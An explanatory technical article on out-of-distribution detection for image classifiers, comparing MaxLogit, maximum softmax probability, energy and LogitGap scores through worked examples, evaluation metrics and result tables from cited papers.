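# Max-Logit Scores and What Softmax Normalization Discards

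## How does a classifier's output show that an input is unfamiliar?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which first compute a raw score, called a logit, for every class. The network chooses the class with the largest logit. That logit also tends to be lower when a picture is unlike the training data, so researchers use it as a warning signal called MaxLogit. An older signal is the largest class probability, which the network obtains by passing the logits through a function called softmax. The two signals often agree, but they can disagree because softmax loses some of the information in the logits.

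In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone uploading a selfie to a food classifier. The classifier should reject the picture, but without a warning signal it will label the selfie as some kind of food.

### From picture to label

A classifier with three classes (cat, dog and horse) receives a photograph of a cat. Its layers reduce the photograph to a list of numbers called the feature vector, written h. In this example h = (2, 1), though real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

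The final layer is linear. It holds a weight vector wₖ and a bias bₖ for each class k, and the logit of class k is

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add the results". If the cat class has weights (1.5, 1) and a bias of 0, its logit is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0 = 4. A logit can be any number, including a negative one. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum:

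pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

| Class | Weights | Bias | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1.5, 1) | 0 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 |
| Dog | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| Horse | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

The exponentials add up to 64.71, so the probability of cat is 54.60 / 64.71 = 0.84, and cat is the predicted class. The probabilities in the table don't add up to exactly 1 because they are rounded. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the logits and the probabilities give the same predicted class.

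Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one picture, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. Here it is 0.17. If the picture had been labeled "dog", the loss would have been 2.17, and training would have pushed the dog logit up and the other two down. Most training recipes add weight decay, which limits the size of the weights by pulling each one slightly towards zero at every step.

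The apparent confidence also depends on the temperature T, a number that divides all the logits before softmax. With T = 2 the cat's probability falls from 0.84 to 0.63, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 0.98. The label stays the same at any positive temperature.

### When none of the classes fits

Given a photograph of a teapot, the same classifier might produce the feature vector (0.4, 0.2). The logits would then be 0.8 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for horse, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the classifier would label the teapot a cat.

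The three probabilities must add up to one, with no fourth entry for "something else", so the largest can never fall below one third. The notation in *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes explicit that the softmax output is a distribution over classes *given that* the input belongs to one of the known classes. A teapot does not meet that condition, and the classifier has no separate number for whether an input meets it.

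One could add a fourth class for everything else, but training it would require pictures of everything else, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the number of such pictures is unlimited. A simpler option is to leave the trained network unchanged, compute a score from its output, and abstain when the score is low. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) give the usual rule, which returns the predicted class if the score is at or above a threshold θ and "unknown" otherwise. They note that most scores of this kind don't change the predicted class. Switching between such scores therefore changes only which inputs the classifier rejects.

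Two scores matter most here.

- The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the largest of the probabilities pₖ. It is 0.84 for the cat and 0.40 for the teapot.
- MaxLogit is the largest of the logits zₖ. It is 4 for the cat and 0.8 for the teapot. Vaze and colleagues call it the maximum logit score, or MLS.

A threshold of 0.5 on MSP, or of 2 on MaxLogit, would accept the cat and reject the teapot. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) proposes a third score, the energy score. Up to sign, it is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is 4.17 for the cat and 1.71 for the teapot.

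All three scores, as written above, are higher for familiar inputs, but sign conventions vary in the literature. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the name MaxLogit, puts a minus sign in front of the largest logit so that a high value means an anomaly. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.maxlogit* does the same. Energy in its original form also has a minus sign, which Liu and colleagues reverse before applying a threshold.

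Nobody has a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up in use, so Liu and colleagues set the threshold from familiar data alone, at a level that accepts a high fraction of familiar inputs. The number of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts then has to be measured.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the historical baseline. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether MSP alone could separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, using ordinary trained classifiers for images, text and speech. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%, which taken at face value would mean that the network had recognised a digit. Real digits still tended to score higher. When a digit and a noise image were picked at random, the digit had the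 higher MSP about 90% of the time. MSP can therefore be misleading as a probability of being right but still useful for ranking inputs, which is all that a threshold needs. The baseline did worse on subtler changes. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, the corresponding figure was 61%, where chance is 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel remark that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text.

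*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was still not trivial to beat.

### Unfamiliar inputs, unknown classes and wrong answers

A low score can serve several purposes, and papers that use the same score may be testing it for different ones.

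Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution. In principle any difference counts, including a change of camera or drawing style, but according to Yang and colleagues, most of the field looks for inputs whose correct label is not one of the classifier's classes. In a typical test, researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten everyday classes, and then give it a mix of CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures from an unrelated collection such as SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

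In open-set recognition, the classifier has to reject inputs from classes absent in training and label the rest correctly. For example, the cat, dog and horse classifier should reject a zebra. The usual test splits one dataset by class, for instance training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back the other four, so that the unknown images have the same visual style as the known ones. Vaze and colleagues would reserve the term "open-set recognition" for new classes like these, not changes in low-level image features. Yang and colleagues say that open-set work traditionally forbids extra training data, whereas OOD detection allows training on outside images. To account for labelling, van den Bergh and colleagues report a correct classification rate, the share of known-class inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly.

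Detecting wrong answers concerns inputs from known classes. For example, a classifier may label a poorly lit photograph of a cat "dog" even though it was trained on cats. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), another survey, places this problem under selective classification, which deals with uncertainty within the training distribution.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting misclassified ones can be treated as one problem, because a user wants to avoid wrong labels whatever their cause. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that OOD benchmarks often neglect this need. They imagine a classifier for apes and bears that is shown an ape of a breed missing from the training set. People could disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but they can easily check whether the classifier answered "ape". An ordinary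 OOD test also counts it as a success when a misclassified picture of a familiar kind is accepted, because the picture is in-distribution. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, respond by splitting the decision into two questions, each with its own score and threshold. The first is whether the input is in-distribution, and the second is whether the label can be trusted if it is. The same score may be used for both questions, but this isn't required.

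### How to grade a score

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 98 inputs in 100 are familiar, a detector that accepts everything is 98% accurate. Researchers use three other measures, and a made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose that a score, higher for more familiar inputs, comes out as follows:

- five familiar pictures: 9, 8, 7, 5, 3
- four unfamiliar pictures: 6, 4, 2, 1

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. The five familiar and four unfamiliar pictures make 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The familiar pictures with scores 9, 8 and 7 each score higher than all four unfamiliar ones, the 5 is higher than three of them, and the 3 is higher than two. The familiar picture therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, an AUROC of 85%. Chance is 50%. AUROC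 needs no threshold, so it makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't measure how a detector performs at the particular threshold a system uses. The 90% for digits against noise was an AUROC. As a rough guide, Hendrycks and Gimpel call values above 90% excellent and values between 60% and 70% poor, though they admit that this grading is debatable.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate, with familiar pictures as the positives. Accepting at least 95% of the five familiar pictures means accepting all five, so the threshold drops to 3. Two of the four unfamiliar pictures, with scores of 6 and 4, are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 50%. A single low-scoring familiar picture determined this result, which is typical of a measure based on the tail of the scores.

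AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of true positives among the inputs the detector marks as positive, and recall is the true positive rate. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking from the top, note the precision at each positive, and average these values. With familiar pictures as positives, the precisions are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7, and AUPR is 90%.

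The *unfamiliar* pictures can instead be the positives, which is natural if one thinks of the detector as an alarm. To catch all four, the detector must flag every score of 6 or less, so it also flags two of the five familiar pictures. FPR95 falls from 50% to 40%, although the scores are the same.

| Measure | Familiar pictures positive | Unfamiliar pictures positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 85% | 85% |
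| FPR95 | 50% | 40% |
| AUPR | 90% | 85% |

AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, because reversing both the scores and the labels keeps every correctly ordered pair correctly ordered. The other metrics change, and papers differ on which class they count as positive. Liu and colleagues use the in-distribution inputs, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs mistaken for in-distribution. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) and the MaxLogit paper by Hendrycks and colleagues use the OOD inputs, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs mistaken for OOD. FPR95 values are therefore not directly comparable between papers that use different conventions.

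AUPR also depends on how common the positives are. Suppose the unfamiliar pictures in the example are the positives, and the familiar ones become ten times as numerous, with the same scores. AUROC stays at 85% and FPR95 at 40%, but AUPR falls from 85% to 60%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier shows the same effect with wrong answers. It misread only 1.69% of its test digits, and MSP separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 97%. With correct answers as positives, AUPR was 100%, barely above the 98% that random scores would give. With errors as positives, it was only 48%, but random scores would give 1.7%.

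## What exactly does softmax throw away?

For a classifier with K classes whose largest logit is z_max, MSP = exp(z_max) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The natural logarithm turns this division into a subtraction:

log MSP = z_max − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The term z_max is MaxLogit, and the other term, the log-sum-exp of the logits, is the energy score, so log MSP is MaxLogit minus the energy score. For the cat photograph, the identity gives 4 − 4.17 = −0.17, and exp(−0.17) is 0.84, the MSP. For the teapot, it gives 0.8 − 1.71 = −0.91, and exp(−0.91) is 0.40. Taking the logarithm preserves order, so log MSP ranks inputs exactly as MSP does.

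The log-sum-exp of K logits lies between z_max and z_max + log K, so the MaxLogit and energy scores differ by at most about 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand.

Liu and colleagues use the identity as an argument against MSP. Familiar inputs tend to have both a higher largest logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gives a CIFAR-10 picture an MSP of 1.0 and a house number from SVHN an MSP of 0.99. The energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11, and the largest logits must be almost the same as these because the MSPs are so close to one. The example is weak evidence against MSP, because a detector only needs to put the inputs in the right order, and 1.0 is still higher than 0.99. Stronger evidence of a loss would be two inputs that MSP and MaxLogit put in opposite orders.

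### Level and spread

If every logit of one input rises by the same number c, called the common offset, the softmax probabilities stay the same but MaxLogit rises by c. The probabilities don't change because exp(zₖ + c) = exp(c) · exp(zₖ), so the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator of softmax and in every term of the denominator, and cancels.

Multiplying the logits by a number has a different effect. Doubling them is the same as halving the temperature, and the probabilities become more extreme. Four sets of logits show both effects:

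| Logits | MaxLogit | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 9.8, 0) | 10 | 0.55 |
| B = (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.91 |
| B doubled = (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.995 |
| B plus 8 = (11, 8, 8) | 11 | 0.91 |

MaxLogit ranks A above B, but MSP reverses the order. A's top two logits are nearly tied, which keeps its MSP low however high they are. Doubling B's logits raises its MSP from 0.91 to 0.995. Adding 8 to each of B's original logits instead leaves its MSP at 0.91 but raises its MaxLogit to 11, above A's.

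Softmax cancels the general level of the logits but responds strongly to their spread. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) give a common but imprecise description in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* when they write that softmax ignores the absolute magnitudes of the logits, because "magnitude" can mean either the level or the spread.

Softmax normalization discards exactly one number per input, the log-sum-exp of the logits, regardless of the number of classes. The probabilities still determine every difference between two logits, because pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). Adding the log-sum-exp to each log-probability recovers the logits: zₖ = log pₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

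MSP loses much more when it keeps only the largest probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_max) gives

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_max − zⱼ)))

where the sum runs over the classes other than the winner. All K − 1 gaps between the winner and its rivals go into a single sum. The logits (0.89, 0, 0) have an MSP of 0.55, the same as A. Their probabilities are 0.55, 0.23 and 0.23, so the classifier weakly prefers one class out of three. For A the probabilities are 0.55, 0.45 and almost zero, so the classifier has all but excluded one class and is torn between the other two. MSP cannot distinguish these cases. MaxLogit has the same kind of blind spot, since it gives (10, 9.8, 0) and (10, 0, 0) the same score.

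To show what softmax discards, Liang and colleagues compare the logits (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) with (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976). Both have an MSP of 0.70, although they regard the second prediction as much more confident. Almost all of the difference between the two sets is a common offset, since adding 0.42 to every logit in the first nearly gives the second. The largest logit exceeds the other two by an average of 1.540 in the first set and 1.543 in the second.

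### Objections from before MaxLogit

Researchers were criticising softmax thresholds several years before the name MaxLogit appeared. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) discusses classifiers that store the average feature vector of each class and choose the class with the nearest average. These classifiers can produce probabilities by applying softmax to minus half of each distance. Bendale and Boult objected that such probabilities do not account for "open space", the region far from all training examples. They wanted the probability of belonging to a class to fall gradually as an input moves into that region.

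The softmax probability need not fall as an input moves away from every class average. Suppose there are two classes, and the score for each is minus half the input's distance from that class's average. An input at the first average and 10 units from the second gets a softmax probability of 0.993 for the first class. An input 100 units from the first average and 110 from the second gets the same probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 5 in both cases. The raw scores for the first class are 0 and −50, so the largest score before softmax easily separates the two inputs.

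Bendale and Boult also rejected thresholds on a softmax over linear scores, the kind that a neural network's final layer computes, because the result does not always decrease as inputs move away from known data. MaxLogit has the same problem. A logit of the form w · h keeps growing as h moves in the direction of w, however far h gets from the training examples. Restoring the offset therefore fixes the problem for distance-based scores but not for linear layers.

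A year later the same two researchers built a detector on the logits themselves. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, observed that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities in every class, and proposed a replacement for softmax called OpenMax. It works as follows:

- For each class, OpenMax averages the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
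- It measures how far those images lie from the average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances.
- For a new image, it uses the fitted distributions to estimate how far the image is an outlier for each of the top few classes, and lowers their logits accordingly.
- The amount removed becomes the logit of an added "unknown" class, and softmax runs over all the classes, including the new one.

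The system rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The paper calls the layer it uses the penultimate one, but this layer holds one score per class immediately before softmax, so its outputs are logits.)

The test used AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. It mixed 50,000 images from those classes with 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial pictures that people don't recognise but the network labels with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. Bendale and Boult suggest that a fooling image can reach a high probability by lowering the other classes' logits, which fits the MSP formula because lower logits shrink the denominator. Its whole logit vector would then differ from that of a real member of the class, even though its largest probability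 looks normal. OpenMax uses both the offset and the rest of the vector, so its success does not show which of the two mattered.

### Why would the offset carry information?

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same offset to all of a picture's logits does not change the loss. The loss therefore does not reward a network for giving familiar pictures a high offset, and it is unclear why a score that includes the offset should be better at finding unfamiliar ones.

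The offset can make MaxLogit rank inputs wrongly. If we add (−2, −1) to the weight vector of every class in the classifier for cats, dogs and horses, the probabilities stay the same for every input, but the logits change. Each logit falls by 5 for the cat photograph, whose feature vector is (2, 1), and by 1 for the teapot, whose feature vector is (0.4, 0.2). MaxLogit therefore drops from 4 to −1 for the cat and from 0.8 to −0.2 for the teapot, so it now rates the teapot as more familiar than the cat, reversing the original network's ranking.

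Whether this happens in practice depends on how training moves the weights. The gradient of the loss tells the training procedure how the loss responds to a small change in each number. With respect to a logit, the gradient is pₖ − 1 for the correct class and pₖ for each of the others. The probabilities add up to one, so these gradients add up to zero. Since zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ, the gradient for the weight vector wₖ is the gradient for the logit multiplied by h. For the cat photograph, correctly labeled, this gives:

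| Class | Gradient for the logit | Gradient for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.156 | (−0.312, −0.156) |
| Dog | 0.114 | (0.228, 0.114) |
| Horse | 0.042 | (0.084, 0.042) |
| Sum | 0 | (0, 0) |

Plain gradient descent subtracts from each weight its gradient times a fixed step size, the learning rate η. The steps for the K weight vectors sum to zero for each picture, and therefore for a batch, so Σₖ wₖ keeps its value from random initialization. This training therefore could not have added (−2, −1) to every class's weight vector.

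Weight decay does change the sum. At each step it multiplies every weight, and therefore the sum, by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. After n steps, the remaining fraction is about exp(−ηλn). With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and 40,000 steps, 14% of the initial sum is left. With λ = 0.0001, 67% is left, so mild weight decay may leave most of the initial sum.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) derives this result as one case of a general rule. If a continuous change to the parameters leaves the loss the same, the gradient has no component along that change. Under suitable conditions, training with infinitely small steps then conserves a corresponding quantity, much as symmetries in physics lead to conservation laws. For the layer before softmax, the conserved quantity is the sum of the weights over classes. With weight decay, the paper predicts that this sum follows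 an exponential curve that doesn't depend on the data or the task.

They tested this by training VGG-16, an image classifier, for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly and decayed faster when weight decay was stronger. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, mostly rescaled the time axis, but at a very high setting of 0.99 it made the sum oscillate as it decayed, which the theory also predicts. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tracked the same kind of sum under ordinary gradient descent. Real training departs slightly from the idealised curve because its steps have finite size, and a correction for this narrowed the gap.

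Adding up the logits of one input gives

Σₖ zₖ = (Σₖ wₖ) · h + Σₖ bₖ

If the weight vectors sum to nearly zero, the first term nearly vanishes, and the logits sum to about the same constant for every input, so their mean z̄ is also about constant. Because MaxLogit equals (z_max − z̄) + z̄, it then ranks inputs by the gap between the largest logit and the mean. Softmax preserves differences between logits, so this gap can be computed from the probabilities alone, as log MSP minus the average of log pₖ over all classes.

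So in this kind of network, normalization discards no information that could help rank inputs. MaxLogit and MSP differ because they summarise the same probability vector in different ways.

In the earlier examples, subtracting the mean from each logit turns A into (3.4, 3.2, −6.6) and B into (2, −1, −1). MaxLogit still ranks A above B, now by 3.4 to 2, so the opposite rankings from MaxLogit and softmax do not depend on the offset. A scores higher because its third logit is far below the other two, which pulls the mean down. B with 8 added to every logit also becomes (2, −1, −1), so it no longer ranks above A.

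### When the logit sum varies

The cancellation requires the same step size for every class. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam break this condition because they divide each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Adam's first step on the cat photograph would turn the gradients −0.312, 0.228 and 0.084 into −1, 1 and 1. These add to 1, so the sum of the three weights would fall by η. Weight decay still pulls the sum towards zero, but the loss gradients can now keep pushing it away. Without weight decay, even plain gradient descent leaves the sum at its random initial value, so (Σₖ wₖ) · h varies with the input for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

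Biases are less of a problem. They may not sum to zero, so the logits may not either, but the biases' sum is the same for every input and cannot change how inputs are ranked. It does affect MaxLogit values, which is one reason not to transfer a threshold from one network to another.

The argument doesn't cover models that obtain their class weights in some other way, such as CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, and nothing forces the vectors for those descriptions to sum to zero.

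Averages reported by Liang and colleagues allow a rough check. For a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10, they give the average largest logit and the average of the other nine. The overall mean follows by arithmetic:

| Pictures | Largest logit | Mean of the others | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 9.02 | −0.12 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.69 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
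| Textures | 5.54 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| SVHN | 5.51 | 0.84 | 1.31 |

From CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the largest logit falls by 3.5 and the overall mean rises by 0.5. The mean is fairly stable, as the weight-sum argument predicts, but it isn't constant. The rise also works against MaxLogit, since the unfamiliar pictures have the higher offset. These figures are averages over whole datasets, and the offset could vary more from one picture to the next.

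CLIP behaves differently. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its largest logit averages 30.8 and the rest average 17.3. On photographs of textures, the averages are 28.7 and 18.9. The gap between the largest logit and the rest is 3.7 smaller on textures, but the general level of the logits (the offset) is 1.6 higher. This cancels a good part of the difference, so the largest logit is only 2.1 lower.

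### LogitGap

Liang and colleagues propose LogitGap, a score equal to the largest logit minus the mean of the others. Adding the same offset to every logit raises both terms equally, so the score doesn't change. Softmax is also unaffected by such an offset, but LogitGap uses no exponentials.

LogitGap is also a multiple of the height above the overall mean. The K logits add up to K z̄, so the others have a mean of (K z̄ − z_max) / (K − 1). Subtracting this from z_max gives

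LogitGap = [(K − 1) z_max − K z̄ + z_max] / (K − 1) = K / (K − 1) · (z_max − z̄)

The factor K / (K − 1) is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. A has a mean of 6.6, so its LogitGap is 1.5 × 3.4 = 5.1. B has a LogitGap of 3. Adding 8 to all of B's logits leaves this unchanged, and doubling them raises it to 6. If the logits sum to the same value for every input, LogitGap and MaxLogit rank inputs identically, so the rankings can differ only when the offset varies between inputs.

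LogitGap is also closely related to an older score. At a high temperature T, exp(z/T) is approximately 1 + z/T, and MSP becomes

MSP ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z̄) / T)

This again ranks inputs by how far the largest logit is above the mean. At T = 1000, the MSP is 0.3345 for A and 0.3340 for B, so A now comes first, as it does under MaxLogit and LogitGap. In 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* tried ten temperatures between 1 and 1000, along with small changes to the image. At the upper end of that range, its softmax score ranked inputs in nearly the same way as LogitGap.

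Liang and colleagues also state a theorem in favour of LogitGap. It assumes that logits lie between −1 and 1, as CLIP's similarities do before the model scales them up, and that the softmax temperature is above 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. They claim that under these assumptions LogitGap accepts no larger a share of OOD inputs than MSP does. But the approximation above implies that the two scores rank inputs almost identically at such temperatures, so any guaranteed advantage would be small.

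The proof does not establish that LogitGap has an advantage over MSP, so the case for LogitGap has to rest on experiments. The proof shows that whenever LogitGap exceeds its threshold λ, MSP exceeds λ / (2(K − 1)). The conclusion follows only if this bound is at least as high as the MSP threshold. But the proof uses a version of LogitGap that divides by K instead of K − 1, and that score cannot exceed 2(K − 1)/K. For any λ the score can reach, the bound is therefore at most 1/K. The largest of K probabilities is never below 1/K, so an MSP threshold that low would reject nothing. Both cases in the proof have this problem.

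### What the experiments compare

In most of the experiments, LogitGap uses only the N largest logits. When there are many classes, most are irrelevant to a given picture, and Liang and colleagues found that the logits of these classes are similar for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They therefore take the largest logit and subtract the mean of those ranked second to N-th. The offset still cancels, but the exact relation to the overall mean no longer holds.

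The default for large problems is to keep 20% of the classes, or N = 200 for ImageNet. An alternative is to use 100 familiar images to choose N. This method creates artificial unfamiliar examples by blending the feature vectors of pairs of images and, for the larger datasets, adding random noise. It then selects the N at which the runner-up logits of the two groups differ most. For ImageNet this gave N = 88, while real OOD images would have given an N between 90 and 110.

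The table gives percentages averaged over several OOD datasets. Familiar inputs are the positives, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted. Liang and colleagues call MSP "MCM" when they apply it to CLIP, but the computation is the same.

| Model and familiar data | MSP (FPR95 / AUROC) | MaxLogit | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet, against new classes | 78.8 / 77.2 | 77.5 / 77.0 | 75.2 / 79.2 |
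| CLIP, ImageNet, against more distant images | 43.7 / 90.7 | 64.9 / 83.8 | 43.4 / 90.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 37.2 / 89.8 | 48.2 / 89.9 | 34.9 / 90.6 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 57.4 / 78.6 | 56.3 / 80.1 | 55.4 / 80.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 49.1 / 84.6 | 50.0 / 84.3 | 47.6 / 84.6 |

LogitGap has the best FPR95 in every row, though often by a small margin. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, its AUROC is practically the same as MSP's. Neither of the older scores is consistently better than the other, and the rows differ in more than the number of classes.

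With CLIP, MaxLogit does worst on the more distant images, which include the textures. It accepted 86% of the texture photographs, compared with 59% for both MSP and LogitGap. This fits the averages above, where the textures raised CLIP's logits across all classes. MSP discards that shared offset, which helped here.

LogitGap's advantage over MSP seems to depend more on N, the number of logits it keeps, than on removing the offset. Removing the offset does not explain the advantage, since neither score depends on it. Liang and colleagues varied N for CLIP on ImageNet and measured FPR95 on NINCO, one of the sets of new classes. FPR95 was 83.3% with three logits, 76.8% with 193, and 79.7% with 993 of the 1,000, the same as MSP. On the other two sets of new classes, LogitGap with 993 logits was also within 0.1 points of MSP. LogitGap therefore had no advantage when it used nearly all the logits,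 and the improvement came from leaving out the tail.

Liang and colleagues argue from an experiment with sound recordings that the cut is not the whole explanation. They divided 50 classes of sounds into 25 familiar and 25 unfamiliar ones and used CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP. LogitGap with five logits had an FPR95 of 17.5%, against 26.4% for MSP. Restricting MSP to the same five logits raised its FPR95 slightly, to 27.9%, so the way of combining the logits clearly mattered here. This may not hold for CLIP on images. If MSP and LogitGap agree there because the softmax is nearly flat, as it is at high temperatures, then applying the same cut to MSP should give it most of the same gain.

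## Why does the largest logit work better when there are many classes?

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MaxLogit because MSP performed poorly on classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes. Large label sets tend to contain classes that look alike, such as the more than one hundred dog breeds in ImageNet. A clear photograph of a husky may get a low MSP because the classifier splits the probability among several similar breeds. The low score then reflects uncertainty about the breed, even though the network was trained on many images of dogs. This problem is much rarer in CIFAR-10, which has a single class for dogs.

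A made-up example with 1,000 classes shows the effect:

| Picture | Logits | MaxLogit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | 12, 11.9 and 11.5 for three breeds, 0 for the other 997 classes | 12 | 0.40 |
| Unfamiliar object | 9 for one class, 0 for the other 999 | 9 | 0.89 |

The unfamiliar object has a higher MSP than the dog but a lower MaxLogit score, so only MaxLogit ranks the dog as more familiar. If the classifier had one dog class with a logit of 12 instead of three breed classes, the dog's MSP would be 0.99.

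The common offset plays no part here. The logits average 0.04 for the dog and 0.01 for the object, so subtracting the mean would barely change either MaxLogit value. The softmax probabilities still show that the network has narrowed 1,000 classes down to three, but MSP loses that information by keeping only the largest probability.

Near-ties can also be a useful sign of unfamiliar content. Suppose the network gives an animal it has never seen the same logits as the dog in the table, and gives most familiar pictures a single logit of 12 with zeros elsewhere. MSP would then separate the new animal (0.40) from the familiar pictures (0.99), but MaxLogit would score them all 12. The argument for MaxLogit therefore holds only if near-ties come mostly from similar classes and rarely from unfamiliar content, which has to be tested empirically.

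### Does the number of classes matter in itself?

Hendrycks and colleagues add that raw logits, being unnormalized, are not affected by the number of classes. MSP certainly is. If one logit is 5 above all the others, which are equal, then

MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−5))

This is 0.94 for 10 classes and 0.13 for 1,000.

The number of classes cannot by itself change how MSP ranks inputs, because it is the same for every input to a given model. If all the logits below the largest are equal, a larger gap between them and the largest always gives a higher MSP, whether K is 10 or 1,000. The class count does change the MSP values, and so the threshold one would choose. Rankings change when some inputs have more logits close to the largest than other inputs do. This is more likely with many classes, but it can also happen with few.

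MaxLogit also depends somewhat on the number of classes, because it is the largest of K logits, one for each class. If the logits of an unfamiliar picture were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest would average about 1.5 with 10 classes and 3.2 with 1,000.

### ImageNet and Places365

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two scores on ResNet-50 networks trained on either ImageNet or Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The unfamiliar inputs included three computer-generated sets: Gaussian noise, whose pixel values come from a normal distribution; Rademacher noise, whose pixel values are each 1 or −1; and blobs, which have more structure than noise. The other sets were photographs. Both networks were tested on textures and on scenes from the LSUN collection. The ImageNet network was also tested on Places365 pictures, and the Places365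 network on 69 held-out scene classes (Places69).

The table gives FPR95 and AUROC percentages from the paper's appendix. Unfamiliar inputs are the positives, so FPR95 is the share of familiar pictures that the detector wrongly flags. The last column shows a third score, KL matching, which is explained in the next part.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
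| ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 2 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 4 / 98 |
| | Rademacher noise | 21 / 89 | 4 / 98 | 15 / 93 |
| | Blobs | 26 / 80 | 32 / 79 | 8 / 99 |
| | Textures | 68 / 80 | 56 / 87 | 59 / 85 |
| | LSUN | 66 / 75 | 63 / 77 | 60 / 79 |
| | Places365 | 64 / 79 | 59 / 83 | 72 / 79 |
| | *Reported mean* | 41.3 / 85.2 | 35.8 / 87.2 | 36.1 / 88.7 |
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 10 / 93 | 6 / 96 | 12 / 93 |
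| | Rademacher noise | 20 / 89 | 10 / 93 | 1 / 100 |
| | Blobs | 59 / 72 | 6 / 98 | 27 / 93 |
| | Textures | 86 / 65 | 72 / 79 | 74 / 79 |
| | Places69 | 88 / 61 | 89 / 64 | 91 / 65 |
| | *Reported mean* | 53.0 / 76.0 | 36.6 / 85.8 | 40.9 / 85.8 |

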